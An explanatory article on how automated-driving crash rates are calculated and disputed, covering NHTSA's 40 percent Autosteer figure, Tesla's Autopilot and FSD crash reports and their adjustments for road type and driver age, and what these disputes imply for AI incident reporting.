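# What disputes over automated-driving safety statistics teach about AI incident reporting

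## How crash rates are calculated and who holds the data

Automated-driving safety statistics measure how often vehicles with some form of driving automation crash, usually alongside a figure for human drivers. Carmakers and robotaxi companies publish most of them. Since 2017, regulators and independent researchers have argued with those companies, and with each other, over whether the figures support the claim people most want to make, that the machine crashes less than a person would. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses automated driving as its example of a wider mistake with deployed AI systems, in which people collect data to monitor a product or satisfy a regulator and then read it as if it were designed for a fair comparison.

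### Driver assistance and driverless systems

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the standard levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, which US regulators also use. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises at all times. Tesla's Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are both Level 2, even though FSD stands for Full Self-Driving. Levels 3, 4 and 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need anyone on standby as long as it stays within its limits, such as particular streets or weather. Level 5 would have no such limits. The driverless taxis of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, are Level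 4.

According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a person using Level 2 features is still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". The system's design determines the person's role, regardless of what the person actually does. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, someone who stops watching the road is still the driver but is driving negligently.

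A Level 2 crash rate therefore measures the driver and the software together. If the software steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time, the trip is recorded as safe miles. A crash is recorded if the software misses a stopped truck while the driver looks at a phone, even though a more attentive driver would have prevented it. Neither outcome shows how the software would perform alone. Whoever counts the crashes also has to decide who was driving when the person took over just before impact. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system switched off less than five seconds beforehand, while the federal reporting rules use a 30-second window.

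### Crashes divided by miles

A crash rate is a count of events divided by exposure, the amount of use over which those events could have happened:

$$r = \frac{\text{crashes}}{\text{miles driven}}$$

Tesla publishes the inverse of this rate, miles per crash. For example, 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles is one crash every 4.2 million miles. A crash rate can mislead because of the definition of a crash, the measure of exposure, or the choice of baseline (the rate used for comparison, usually that of human drivers). It can also mislead because of selection effects, which arise when a system has easier or harder conditions, or different drivers, than the baseline.

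The definition alone can move a rate enormously. Between 2012 and 2014 a US research project known as SHRP 2 recorded about 3,500 people driving their own cars. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, gives its crash rates per 100 million miles, weighted to match the ages of licensed drivers:

| What counts as a crash | Freeways | Other roads | All roads |
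|---|---|---|---|
| An airbag deploys | 29 | 26 | 27 |
| Severe: airbag, injury, rollover or a large sudden change of speed | 160 | 293 | 257 |
| Severe, or serious enough to report to police | 386 | 776 | 668 |
| Any crash, however minor | 955 | 3,231 | 2,602 |

These are the same people on the same trips, and the rate varies almost a hundredfold.

A seemingly objective definition of a serious crash can mislead when applied to a different kind of fleet. Analysts often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but operators of automated fleets tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 federal reports in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which only the other party's was. Reversing crashes make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers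 if any tow counts, but no driverless reversing crash qualifies if only tows of the other vehicle count.

Exposure, here the miles driven, matters because a raw incident count mostly reflects how much a fleet drives. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates this with self-driving entries in a public database of AI incidents. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly count stayed flat while incidents per million autonomous miles in California drifted downward. Chance could easily produce such a drift (p = 0.274), but the count alone would not have suggested one.

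Miles can also be the wrong unit, because injuries depend on how many people are in the car and driverless taxis often run empty. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of 167 driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human-driven crashes. But the automated vehicle had no passenger in 87 of the 167, and when it was occupied, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes. Empty cars therefore account for a good part of the apparent gap, and that part isn't evidence of careful driving.

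Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which drivers are counted. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) attribute 11,921 deaths in 2019, a third of all US road deaths, to crashes that alcohol caused. An automated car that only matched the national average would therefore be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

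Some comparisons use narrower baselines. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, calculated human crash rates for several urban areas and separated freeways from surface streets. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers in the same city and excluded freeways. Tesla prefers to compare its cars under automation with its cars under manual control, because both send data back to the company through the same channels. This removes differences between makes of car but doesn't account for when and where drivers choose to switch the system on.

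### Adjusting for different roads

Autopilot shows how much road type can affect crash rates. Goodall draws on a study of a small group of cars, mostly Teslas, in which 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manually driven miles. Fast roads have fewer crashes per mile by most definitions, so Autopilot would look safer than manual driving even if it did nothing to prevent crashes.

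The usual remedy is a standardised rate, the rate a system would show if its miles fell across conditions in the same proportions as the baseline's:

$$R_{\text{std}} = \sum_i w_i \, r_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the baseline's miles in condition $i$ (such as freeways), and $r_i$ is the system's crash rate in that condition.

Take the first quarter of 2021. Tesla's figures work out to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on, and 48.8 for manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla published no split by road type, so Goodall had to borrow one from SHRP 2, where people crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. If the same ratio holds for Autopilot, then

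$$0.93\,r_f + 0.07 \times 2.01\,r_f = 23.9$$

which gives about 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. In SHRP 2, 28% of miles were on freeways. Reweighting to that mix gives 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6. The manual rate hardly moves (49.5), because manual Tesla driving already had nearly that mix. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter drops from 51% to 22%. Averaged over eleven quarters it drops from 43% to 10%, and in two of those quarters Autopilot comes out worse than manual driving.

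The formula corrects only for differences in the conditions an analyst has listed. The sum above includes road type but not congestion or weather. Goodall notes that drivers have a habit of switching Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, both of which are riskier than cruising in lane. The sum doesn't account for this either. If a system never drives in snow, it has no crash rate for snow, and the formula can't produce one by weighting the other rates.

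It also depends on the borrowed ratio. Goodall took the ratio from the third row of the table above, which combines severe and police-reportable crashes, as the nearest match to Tesla's definition, which counts crashes that set off an airbag or other active restraint. In the airbag row, freeways have a slightly higher crash rate than other roads, and correcting with that row's ratio would leave Autopilot's advantage more or less intact. That row is based on about nine crashes in 35 million miles, far too few to justify using it instead. But the 10% is still an estimate that depends on an assumption about Autopilot that only Tesla has the data to test.

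### The records

Police reports are the broadest source of data on human driving and supply most baselines, but they have serious gaps. Goodall (2024) points out in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that the report form has no entry for whether automation was on. The minimum damage that triggers a report ranges from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Officers without medical training rate the severity of injuries, usually without examining anyone.

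About 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, according to estimates by Blincoe and colleagues for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Underreporting falls as injuries get worse. Police records miss 34% of people with minor injuries, 6% of those with serious injuries and none of those killed.

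Companies and independent researchers both cite the 60% and the 32%, but these numbers are less certain than they look. They are based on a survey of roughly 2,300 households in 2009 and 2010. The survey alone put the police-unreported share of damage-only vehicles at 36%. Insurance records indicated many more crashes than the survey had found, and Blincoe and colleagues carried the resulting higher estimate forward to 2019. The 60% also includes crashes that drivers reported but police did not file a report on because the damage fell below the local threshold.

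Suppose an operator reports every scrape and its cars drive exactly as safely as people do. If police reports capture 40% of human drivers' damage-only crashes and 68% of their injury crashes, the operator's damage-only crash rate would look 2.5 times as high as the human rate, and its injury crash rate about 1.5 times as high. An analyst can add an estimate of the missing crashes to the human rate, but overestimating them would make the automated cars look safer than they are by comparison.

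Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, describe two alternatives. Researchers can count only severe crashes, few of which are missing from the data, but this leaves a much smaller sample. Or they can read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Teoh and colleagues took the second approach, but they admit that it is subjective and that nobody can keep it up as fleets grow.

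Insurance claims include some crashes that are missing from police records, but about a fifth of the damage-only vehicles in the household survey never led to an insurance report. Insurers also tend to have better data on how many cars they cover than on how far those cars are driven. Chen and Shladover raise this objection to a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. The comparison used estimated annual mileage for the human drivers and pooled data from San Francisco and Phoenix.

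The most detailed crash records are in the vehicle and with its maker. On-board recorders can log whether automation was on and how the crash unfolded, and telemetry, the data a vehicle sends back to the company, can deliver that information within minutes. But coverage is uneven. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to its own data, warns that a company with good telemetry may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them.

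### What the regulator can demand

Federal law lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". Since 2021, NHTSA has used this power to make named companies report certain crashes involving Level 2 and automated driving systems. Under the current version of the requirement, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025; "the Order"), a company that fails to report fully and on time risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

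But the Order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The agency therefore receives crash reports without the exposure data needed to calculate crash rates, and usually only the manufacturer has both. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and California collects some mileage under its own rules. No national rule requires companies to report exposure data, and in 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, asked NHTSA to create one.

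The public sees less than NHTSA does because a company may ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions its designers intended, and the written account of the crash. Even when the account is public, it is the company's own description. Jang had a language model read such accounts and judge which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in seven.

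Company analyses still have some value. Lin and colleagues point out that only someone with an operator's access can make some worthwhile comparisons, and that the operator also has an interest in the results.

### From crashes to AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. Examples include a driverless car injuring a cyclist, a chatbot giving medical advice that puts someone in hospital, and a software agent wiping a firm's customer records. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss or a hazard.

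The problems with crash rates also apply to AI incident rates. Lin and colleagues note that a model with more users, or with users in more varied settings, may accumulate more failures without being any less reliable. Chatbots have no equivalent of miles driven, so somebody has to choose whether to measure exposure in conversations, tasks or hours of operation. How often people fail at the same tasks is often unknown. The company whose product is being assessed usually owns the logs. What would companies have to count and disclose, and who would have to be able to check it, before a tally of AI incidents could support a claim that a system is safe?

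## Early Autopilot claims: the 40 percent figure and Tesla's quarterly reports

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a truck trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA opened a defect investigation the following month and closed it on January 19, 2017. According to the closing report from NHTSA (2017), the driver neither braked nor steered, although the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds. The car's automatic emergency braking did nothing either, because Tesla had not designed it for crossing traffic. The agency identified no defect, but added that closing the case was not a finding that none existed.

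Tesla quoted one short paragraph of that report for the next two years. The paragraph was about Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane; the other part is a cruise control that adjusts to the speed of the car ahead. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, partly as a software update to cars already on the road, so thousands of owners had driven the same car first without Autosteer and then with it. NHTSA used Tesla's mileage and airbag records for 43,781 cars to calculate airbag crashes per million miles before and after installation, and wrote that the rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". The rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8, according to Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds*. NHTSA gave no counts of crashes or miles, so outsiders could not check the calculation or judge how much of the drop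 might be due to chance.

### Before and after, not on and off

A footnote in the closing report states that the rates cover all miles and "are not limited to actual Autopilot use". NHTSA compared crash rates before and after cars received Autosteer, rather than with the feature on and off. A crash on a city street with the driver steering by hand counted as an "after" crash if the car had Autosteer installed.

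A 40% fall is surprisingly large. If owners used Autosteer for a third of their miles, and those miles were about as risky as the rest, then even preventing every crash while it was on would cut the overall crash rate by only a third. Either owners were using Autosteer for a large share of their driving, or something else had changed as well.

Some of the "before" miles also predate automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning and blind spot warning, which Tesla had switched on before it released Autopilot, so Autopilot was not the only change. NHTSA also had no control group. It could have asked Tesla for records of cars of the same models and years that never received Autopilot, and checked whether their crash rate fell too.

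Tesla publicized the figure anyway. Elon Musk, its chief executive, posted the sentence on Twitter the day the report came out. In March 2018, Walter Huang died when his Model X hit a highway barrier in California with Autopilot on. Tesla responded in part by saying that the US government had found that Autopilot's first version reduced crash rates "by as much as 40%". A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018) said Tesla's claims about relative safety ranged from "lacking" to "ludicrous on their face".

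In a statement that May, NHTSA called its own work a "cursory comparison" that had not assessed how effective Autosteer was, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Chief Contradicts Tesla Safety Claims on Autopilot* (2018). The agency had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, since that would have been a reason to keep investigating. A rough calculation is a reasonable way to look for an obvious problem but a poor way to measure a benefit, and NHTSA had written up the result as if it had measured a benefit.

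### The missing miles

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. It had received nothing by June, so it sued. Three weeks later NHTSA refused the request, arguing that disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". In September 2018 the judge, Dabney Friedrich, declined to rule for either side, but she was plainly unconvinced by the case for secrecy. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, she remarked that the agency's investigator appeared to have only divided airbag activations by miles. The founder of Safety Research & Strategies often works with Randy Whitfield, who runs Quality Control Systems. NHTSA handed over the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

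*NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) lists 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles after. These totals give rates of 1.33 and 0.81 crashes per million miles, so NHTSA had divided correctly, but the 64.8 million figure was the problem.

NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage at installation. Tesla apparently provided the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after. The two readings matched for 5,714 cars, which gave their exact mileage at installation. For most of the other cars, the readings differed or at least one was missing. NHTSA included only the miles it could place before or after installation and counted the rest as zero.

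An invented example shows what this does to a crash rate. A fleet has 10 crashes in 10 million miles before a software update, and another 10 crashes in 10 million miles after it. The true rate is 1.0 per million throughout. But suppose the records include all the crashes and only 6 million of the earlier miles:

$$\frac{10}{6} = 1.67 \quad\text{before}, \qquad \frac{10}{10} = 1.0 \quad\text{after}$$

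The update now seems to have cut crashes by 40%, and nothing about the driving has changed.

In the real data the holes were mostly on the "before" side:

| What Tesla's readings showed | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
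| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading, so NHTSA assumed Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

(Another 135 cars had odder gaps in their records and hardly affect the result.)

The bottom two rows contribute 18 earlier crashes but no earlier miles. Leaving those rows out reduces the fall from 39% to about 11%, with 1.05 crashes per million miles before and 0.94 after. That still ignores the gap between readings in the second row, roughly 59 million miles, which is more than two and a half times the earlier miles that NHTSA counted for those cars. Nobody knows how many of those miles were driven before installation. If half were, the rates are 0.72 before and 0.75 after, and the fall disappears. Half is only a guess, but NHTSA's method in effect assigned none of those miles to either period, which is certainly wrong.

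Quality Control Systems put most weight on the top row, the only group with complete mileage. In that group, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. News coverage focused on this increase because it reversed the government's finding. But this figure is weak too. It compares 32 crashes with 64, and by a standard calculation the true change could plausibly be anything from a rise of a few percent to more than a doubling. The firm also ran a regression that allowed for mileage, and got odds of an airbag crash 2.4 times as high after installation. In the same regression, cars became less likely to crash the further they drove. Quality Control Systems suggested that crashed cars might have spent a long time in the repair shop, or that the data might be bad.

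We would also expect the recorded crash rate to rise even if Autosteer did nothing, because a car entered the data only if it lasted long enough to receive Autopilot. A crash that wrecked a car beyond repair in early 2015 is therefore missing from the "before" column, while a similar crash in 2016 is counted in the "after" column. Of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before installation, 83 were driven afterward. That share is very high for crashes of that severity because the sample excluded cars destroyed before they could receive Autopilot.

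These records probably can't show whether Autosteer made people safer or less safe. The insurance evidence that Quality Control Systems cites is also mixed. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research body, found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

### How NHTSA and Tesla replied

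NHTSA said it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest" and would comment as appropriate, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Tesla objected that Quality Control Systems had thrown out all but 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, and that the remaining data represented about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by 2019 and about 1% of their Autopilot miles. The company also repeated that NHTSA had found no defect and cited its own newer figures, drawn from about two billion miles.

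The first objection has some merit against the 59% figure, which rests on an unusual eighth of the fleet, but it doesn't support the 40% figure. The other cars were left out because nobody knew how far they had driven before installation, and their large number doesn't make up for the missing odometer readings. The distance Teslas had travelled by 2019 is irrelevant to a claim about 2016.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Insurance Journal that an overworked NHTSA had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended. This charitable account seems right about how the number began, but it is less of an excuse for the agency's withholding the data behind it for 21 months.

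### Tesla's quarterly reports, 2018 to 2025

The newer figures in Tesla's reply came from a series of reports it had started in October 2018. The first, covering the third quarter of that year, listed one crash or near miss per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.92 million miles without it, beside a national figure of one crash per 492,000 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla touts Autopilot’s safety record, though experts allege data shenanigans*. These figures at least separated driving with Autopilot on from driving with it off, which NHTSA's comparison had not.

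By the third quarter of 2025, Tesla was reporting one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, one per 993,000 without it, and a US average of one per 702,000, as quoted in Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Tesla said Autopilot users were about nine times less likely to crash than the average American driver. Nedelea (2025) points out in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* that the Autopilot figure peaked at 7.63 million miles per crash in the first quarter of 2024. In each of the first three quarters of 2025, Autopilot went fewer miles per crash than in the same quarter a year before.

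The baselines also moved. The national figure was 492,000 miles per crash in the first report and 436,000 in the second, according to Leftlane News' *Tesla's Q4 safety report shows slight increase in Autopilot accident rate*. It had reached 670,000 in the report covered by Kothari (2024) in *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*. A rise of more than half in a few years is hard to attribute to safer American driving alone. Meanwhile, the figure for Teslas driven without Autopilot fell from 1.92 million miles per crash to 993,000. One possible innocent explanation is that automation has taken over more of the easy miles, leaving people with the hard ones. Tesla also changed what it counted in that category, which is another possible innocent explanation.

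### What the national comparison mixes up

Tesla recommends Autopilot mainly for limited-access highways, while the national figure covers every kind of road. This mismatch is the best-known objection to the comparison, and it matters a great deal, but the definition of a crash may matter more.

Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deploys. In its 2020 Impact Report, it estimates that this includes nearly any crash at about 12 mph or above. The government figures also include minor crashes in which no restraint deployed, if they were reported to the police. Drivers in the SHRP 2 study had an airbag crash about once every 3.7 million miles, and a crash that was severe or serious enough to report to police about once every 150,000 miles. Tesla's 2018 figure of 3.34 million miles per crash with Autopilot looks ordinary next to the first rate and 22 times better than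 the second. The airbag rate is based on very few crashes, and Tesla's definition covers more than airbags. The right comparison is somewhere in the wide range between the two rates, and Goodall concluded that the unclear threshold made a direct comparison with the general public impossible.

Some mismatches make Tesla look worse. 24/7 Wall St. (2018) noted that Tesla's 2018 reports counted "crash-like" events, including near misses, while the national figure counted only crashes. Tesla also describes the national figure as a rate of crashes, so a collision between two cars counts once, whereas a rate for Teslas counts every Tesla in a collision, whoever caused it.

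Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and newer cars have more safety equipment. Their owners are richer and older than average. These differences would give Teslas a good record against the national figure even if Autopilot didn't exist. In the first report, Teslas driven without Autopilot did go almost four times as far between crashes as the national average.

### Goodall's adjustments

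Goodall compares Teslas driven on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually over the eleven quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021. Correcting for road type cuts Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%.

Autopilot's 10% advantage is an average, and the quarterly results vary widely. Autopilot does 9% worse than manual driving in the last quarter of 2019 and about 30% better in early 2020. Its average advantage is under 2% over the six quarters to the end of 2019 and 19% over the next five. Better software could explain the increase, as could unusual traffic during the pandemic.

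Goodall also adjusted for age. A survey of 424 Tesla owners found almost none under 25 (0.7%, against 12% of licensed drivers) and a great many between 55 and 74 (47.5%, against 27%). Young drivers crash far more than anyone else. In SHRP 2, drivers under 25 had 1,413 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, while those aged 40 to 54 had 501. Applying the SHRP 2 rates for each age group to the two populations gives:

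$$\text{Tesla owners: } 617 \qquad \text{all licensed drivers: } 685$$

A population with the national spread of ages would crash about 11% more than one with the ages of Tesla owners. Goodall raised both the Autopilot and the manual crash rates by that amount, so the gap between them stays at 10%. The age correction matters when comparing Teslas with the rest of the country. It doesn't show whether older or younger owners use Autopilot more, and nobody outside Tesla has data on that.

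The 10% depends on estimates that freeways account for 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles. These estimates come from an unpublished study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, many of them driven around Boston and none later than early 2018. The study recorded speed limits rather than road types, so Goodall treated any road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway. Research on other makes suggests how far off the 10% could be. Drivers of a Cadillac with a similar system did 99% of their automated miles on freeways, while drivers of two European models did between 81% and 93%. Goodall's formula would give Autopilot an advantage of 4% if its freeway share were 99%, and 19% if it were 81%.

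The estimate is just as sensitive to the borrowed ratio. If crashes were 2.3 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them, instead of 2.01, Autopilot's advantage would vanish. With the ratio for all crashes in SHRP 2, however minor, which is about 3.4, Autopilot would look roughly 30% worse than manual driving. That ratio is a bad match for Tesla's definition of a crash, and there is no reason to prefer it. Still, a modest change in a ratio taken from other people's cars can reverse the result, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether Autopilot is safer. It does show that road type could plausibly explain most of the 43%.

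### The revised figures

Goodall's calculation used the numbers Tesla had published at the time. In January 2023, after a year in which it had added no new quarters, Tesla replaced them. Goodall's 2024 note compares the old figures, which survive on the Internet Archive, with the new ones. (Goodall has served as a paid expert witness for plaintiffs suing Tesla, and discloses this in the note.)

Tesla said it made the changes because it had found events in which no restraint deployed, crashes it had counted twice, and invalid or duplicate mileage records. The effect on the Autopilot series was modest, ranging from 11% lower to 13% higher in individual quarters and averaging about 4% lower. The larger change was to the comparison, because Tesla merged two categories of manual driving it had previously reported separately, with and without active safety features.

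A merged rate should fall between the rates that went into it, close to whichever category had more miles. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with safety features and 102.2 without. The merged rate was 101.6. If $w$ is the share of manual miles with safety features on, then

$$48.8\,w + 102.2\,(1-w) = 101.6$$

and $w$ is about 1%. Taken at face value, Tesla drivers were doing 99% of their manual miles with the safety features off.

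That is very hard to believe. Automatic emergency braking in a Tesla turns on by default whenever the car starts, and a driver who doesn't want it has to turn it off in a menu on every trip. When researchers checked cars of other makes at dealers' service departments in 2016, 93% of the front crash prevention systems were on. Goodall also found that the merged rate was higher than both of the old rates in eight of the eleven quarters, although an average of the two would have to fall between them. Tesla's corrections to individual crashes may explain some of that discrepancy.

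Goodall considers three explanations. Tesla might have counted a mile as "with safety features" only if every feature was running at once, but that can't happen, since one feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph. It might have used another classification that it never described. Or it might have left out some of the crashes and miles with safety features on. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and Goodall does not accuse Tesla of anything deliberate.

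Autopilot's apparent advantage depends heavily on which series is used. For the first quarter of 2021, its raw advantage is 51% under the old figures and 79% under the new ones, almost entirely because the revision doubled the manual crash rate. Applying Goodall's road-type correction to all eleven quarters gives an average advantage of about 38% with the revised figures, compared with 10% with the original ones. With the same correction, Autopilot's crash rate in the third quarter of 2025 is about a quarter of the manual rate. Adjusting for highways therefore nearly eliminates Tesla's advantage in the early figures but leaves a large gap in the later ones, so critics are wrong when they sometimes say that the adjustment makes the advantage disappear. The size of the remaining gap depends on a manual category that Tesla has never properly explained.

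### Tesla's defence

Tesla defends its method first by citing the quality of its records. It logs the exact miles each car drives with Autopilot on or off, and when a car crashes, it receives an alert with the car's state. Police data are much less complete. Tesla also argues that its counting is conservative, because it includes crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact and counts crashes regardless of fault. In more than 35% of the Autopilot crashes in the 2020 report, another vehicle rear-ended the Tesla.

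The records are a strength because no other maker published anything comparable, and a car that logs its own mileage by driving mode avoids the guesswork in surveys and police forms. They may miss some crashes, since a violent crash on a rural road can cut the connection that the alert depends on. Quality Control Systems raised this concern about the 2016 data. The point about fault is weaker, because the comparison figures also include crashes in which people driving by hand were rear-ended.

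Tesla also argues that police records miss as many as half of all crashes, which would make the national average look better than it is. The point is fair, but unreported crashes are mostly minor, and most wouldn't set off an airbag or count under Tesla's own rule. Adding them to the national figure would widen the mismatch between its definition of a crash and Tesla's. In its later account of its methods, Tesla accepts that most crashes in the main police-reported sample set off no airbag or other restraint. Its newer tables for FSD (Supervised) use a national baseline of more serious crashes and separate highways from other roads.

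The same account calls a comparison within Tesla's own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. This is better than the national comparison, but it doesn't correct for drivers' choices about when to turn Autopilot on. Tesla could largely correct for those choices with records of where and when each mile was driven, but the quarterly reports gave a single average for each kind of driving, without the crash and mile counts used to calculate it.

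## Tesla's crash tables for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), 2025–2026

In November 2025 Tesla opened a web page of crash figures for FSD (Supervised), which steers on city streets as well as highways. Tesla first reported 715 major collisions in North America over more than 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles, compared with a US average of one every 698,781 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025).

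Tesla later published much fuller tables in *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators. The name refers to the provision of EU law under which a country can approve technology that existing rules don't allow. The dashboard lists collisions and miles for each type of road, which the Autopilot quarterly reports never did. Outsiders can therefore adjust for road type without using a ratio calculated from other cars.

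### What Tesla counts

Tesla takes its definitions of major and minor collisions from the federal regulation on crash recorders. A major collision is one that deploys an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner. A minor collision deploys none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds.

The speed threshold suits collisions between cars but is poor at detecting collisions with pedestrians. If a two-tonne car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by less than 2 km/h. A Tesla could therefore kill a pedestrian without the crash appearing in the tables, even as a minor collision, unless the impact also triggered a restraint. The tables don't list deaths separately. In the critique *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025), a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, calls this a serious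 omission because Tesla must already report known deaths to NHTSA.

As with Autopilot, Tesla counts a collision as an FSD crash if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, compared with 30 seconds in the federal rules. Suppose FSD turns into the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and the car is hit eight seconds later while the driver is still trying to get out of the way. Tesla counts that as a manual crash. The rule can also wrongly attribute a crash to FSD if a driver takes over needlessly and hits something within five seconds.

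### Adjusting for road type

The main table gives major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. The FSD column includes only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer on-board computer. The manual column covers Teslas with active safety features. Arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads are mostly residential and service streets.

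| Road class | FSD collisions | FSD miles (millions) | FSD rate | Manual collisions | Manual miles (millions) | Manual rate | FSD compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 0.118 | 2,430 | 11,409 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 0.144 | 1,153 | 2,511 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 0.383 | 6,275 | 8,258 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
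| Local access | 49 | 82 | 0.597 | 2,810 | 2,812 | 0.999 | 40% lower |
| All roads | 382 | 1,912 | 0.200 | 12,668 | 24,990 | 0.507 | 61% lower |

The 61% in the bottom row is partly due to where people use FSD. Highways account for 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles, while local streets account for 4% and 11%. In manual driving, major collisions are nearly five times as frequent per mile on local streets as on highways.

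To remove that difference, we can weight FSD's four rates by the manual fleet's road mix:

$$0.457(0.118) + 0.100(0.144) + 0.330(0.383) + 0.113(0.597) = 0.262$$

The manual rate stays at 0.507, so FSD's rate is 48% lower. Weighting both columns by FSD's road mix gives 49%, so the choice of weights hardly matters. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, since a standard calculation puts its plausible range at about 42% to 54%. The result is similar for minor collisions, where FSD's rate is 52% lower after the same adjustment.

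The correction therefore reduces FSD's advantage far less than it reduced Autopilot's in the original quarterly figures, where Goodall's adjustment left only 10%. FSD's advantage also looks new, since the same calculation for January to October 2024 gives a crude advantage of 52% and an adjusted one of only 22%, although with just 106 FSD collisions that year the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 37%. Tesla released a major new version of the software at the end of 2024. Better software would produce this pattern, but so would a change in who was using FSD or in how readily they took over. Urban collectors are the only one of the four road classes where the fall in FSD's rate, 43%, is clearly more than chance. The highway rate rose 17%, which is within the range of chance.

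### Easy miles and hard miles

Sorting by road class does not account for differences within a class, and Tesla lists four that it does not control for: traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day, and the difficulty of the situation, such as unprotected turns or construction zones. Tesla acknowledges that any of these could affect when drivers choose FSD, and says regulators should not read the results "as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". It is less cautious on its public safety page, where it calls the improvement in real-world safety "clear and undeniable".

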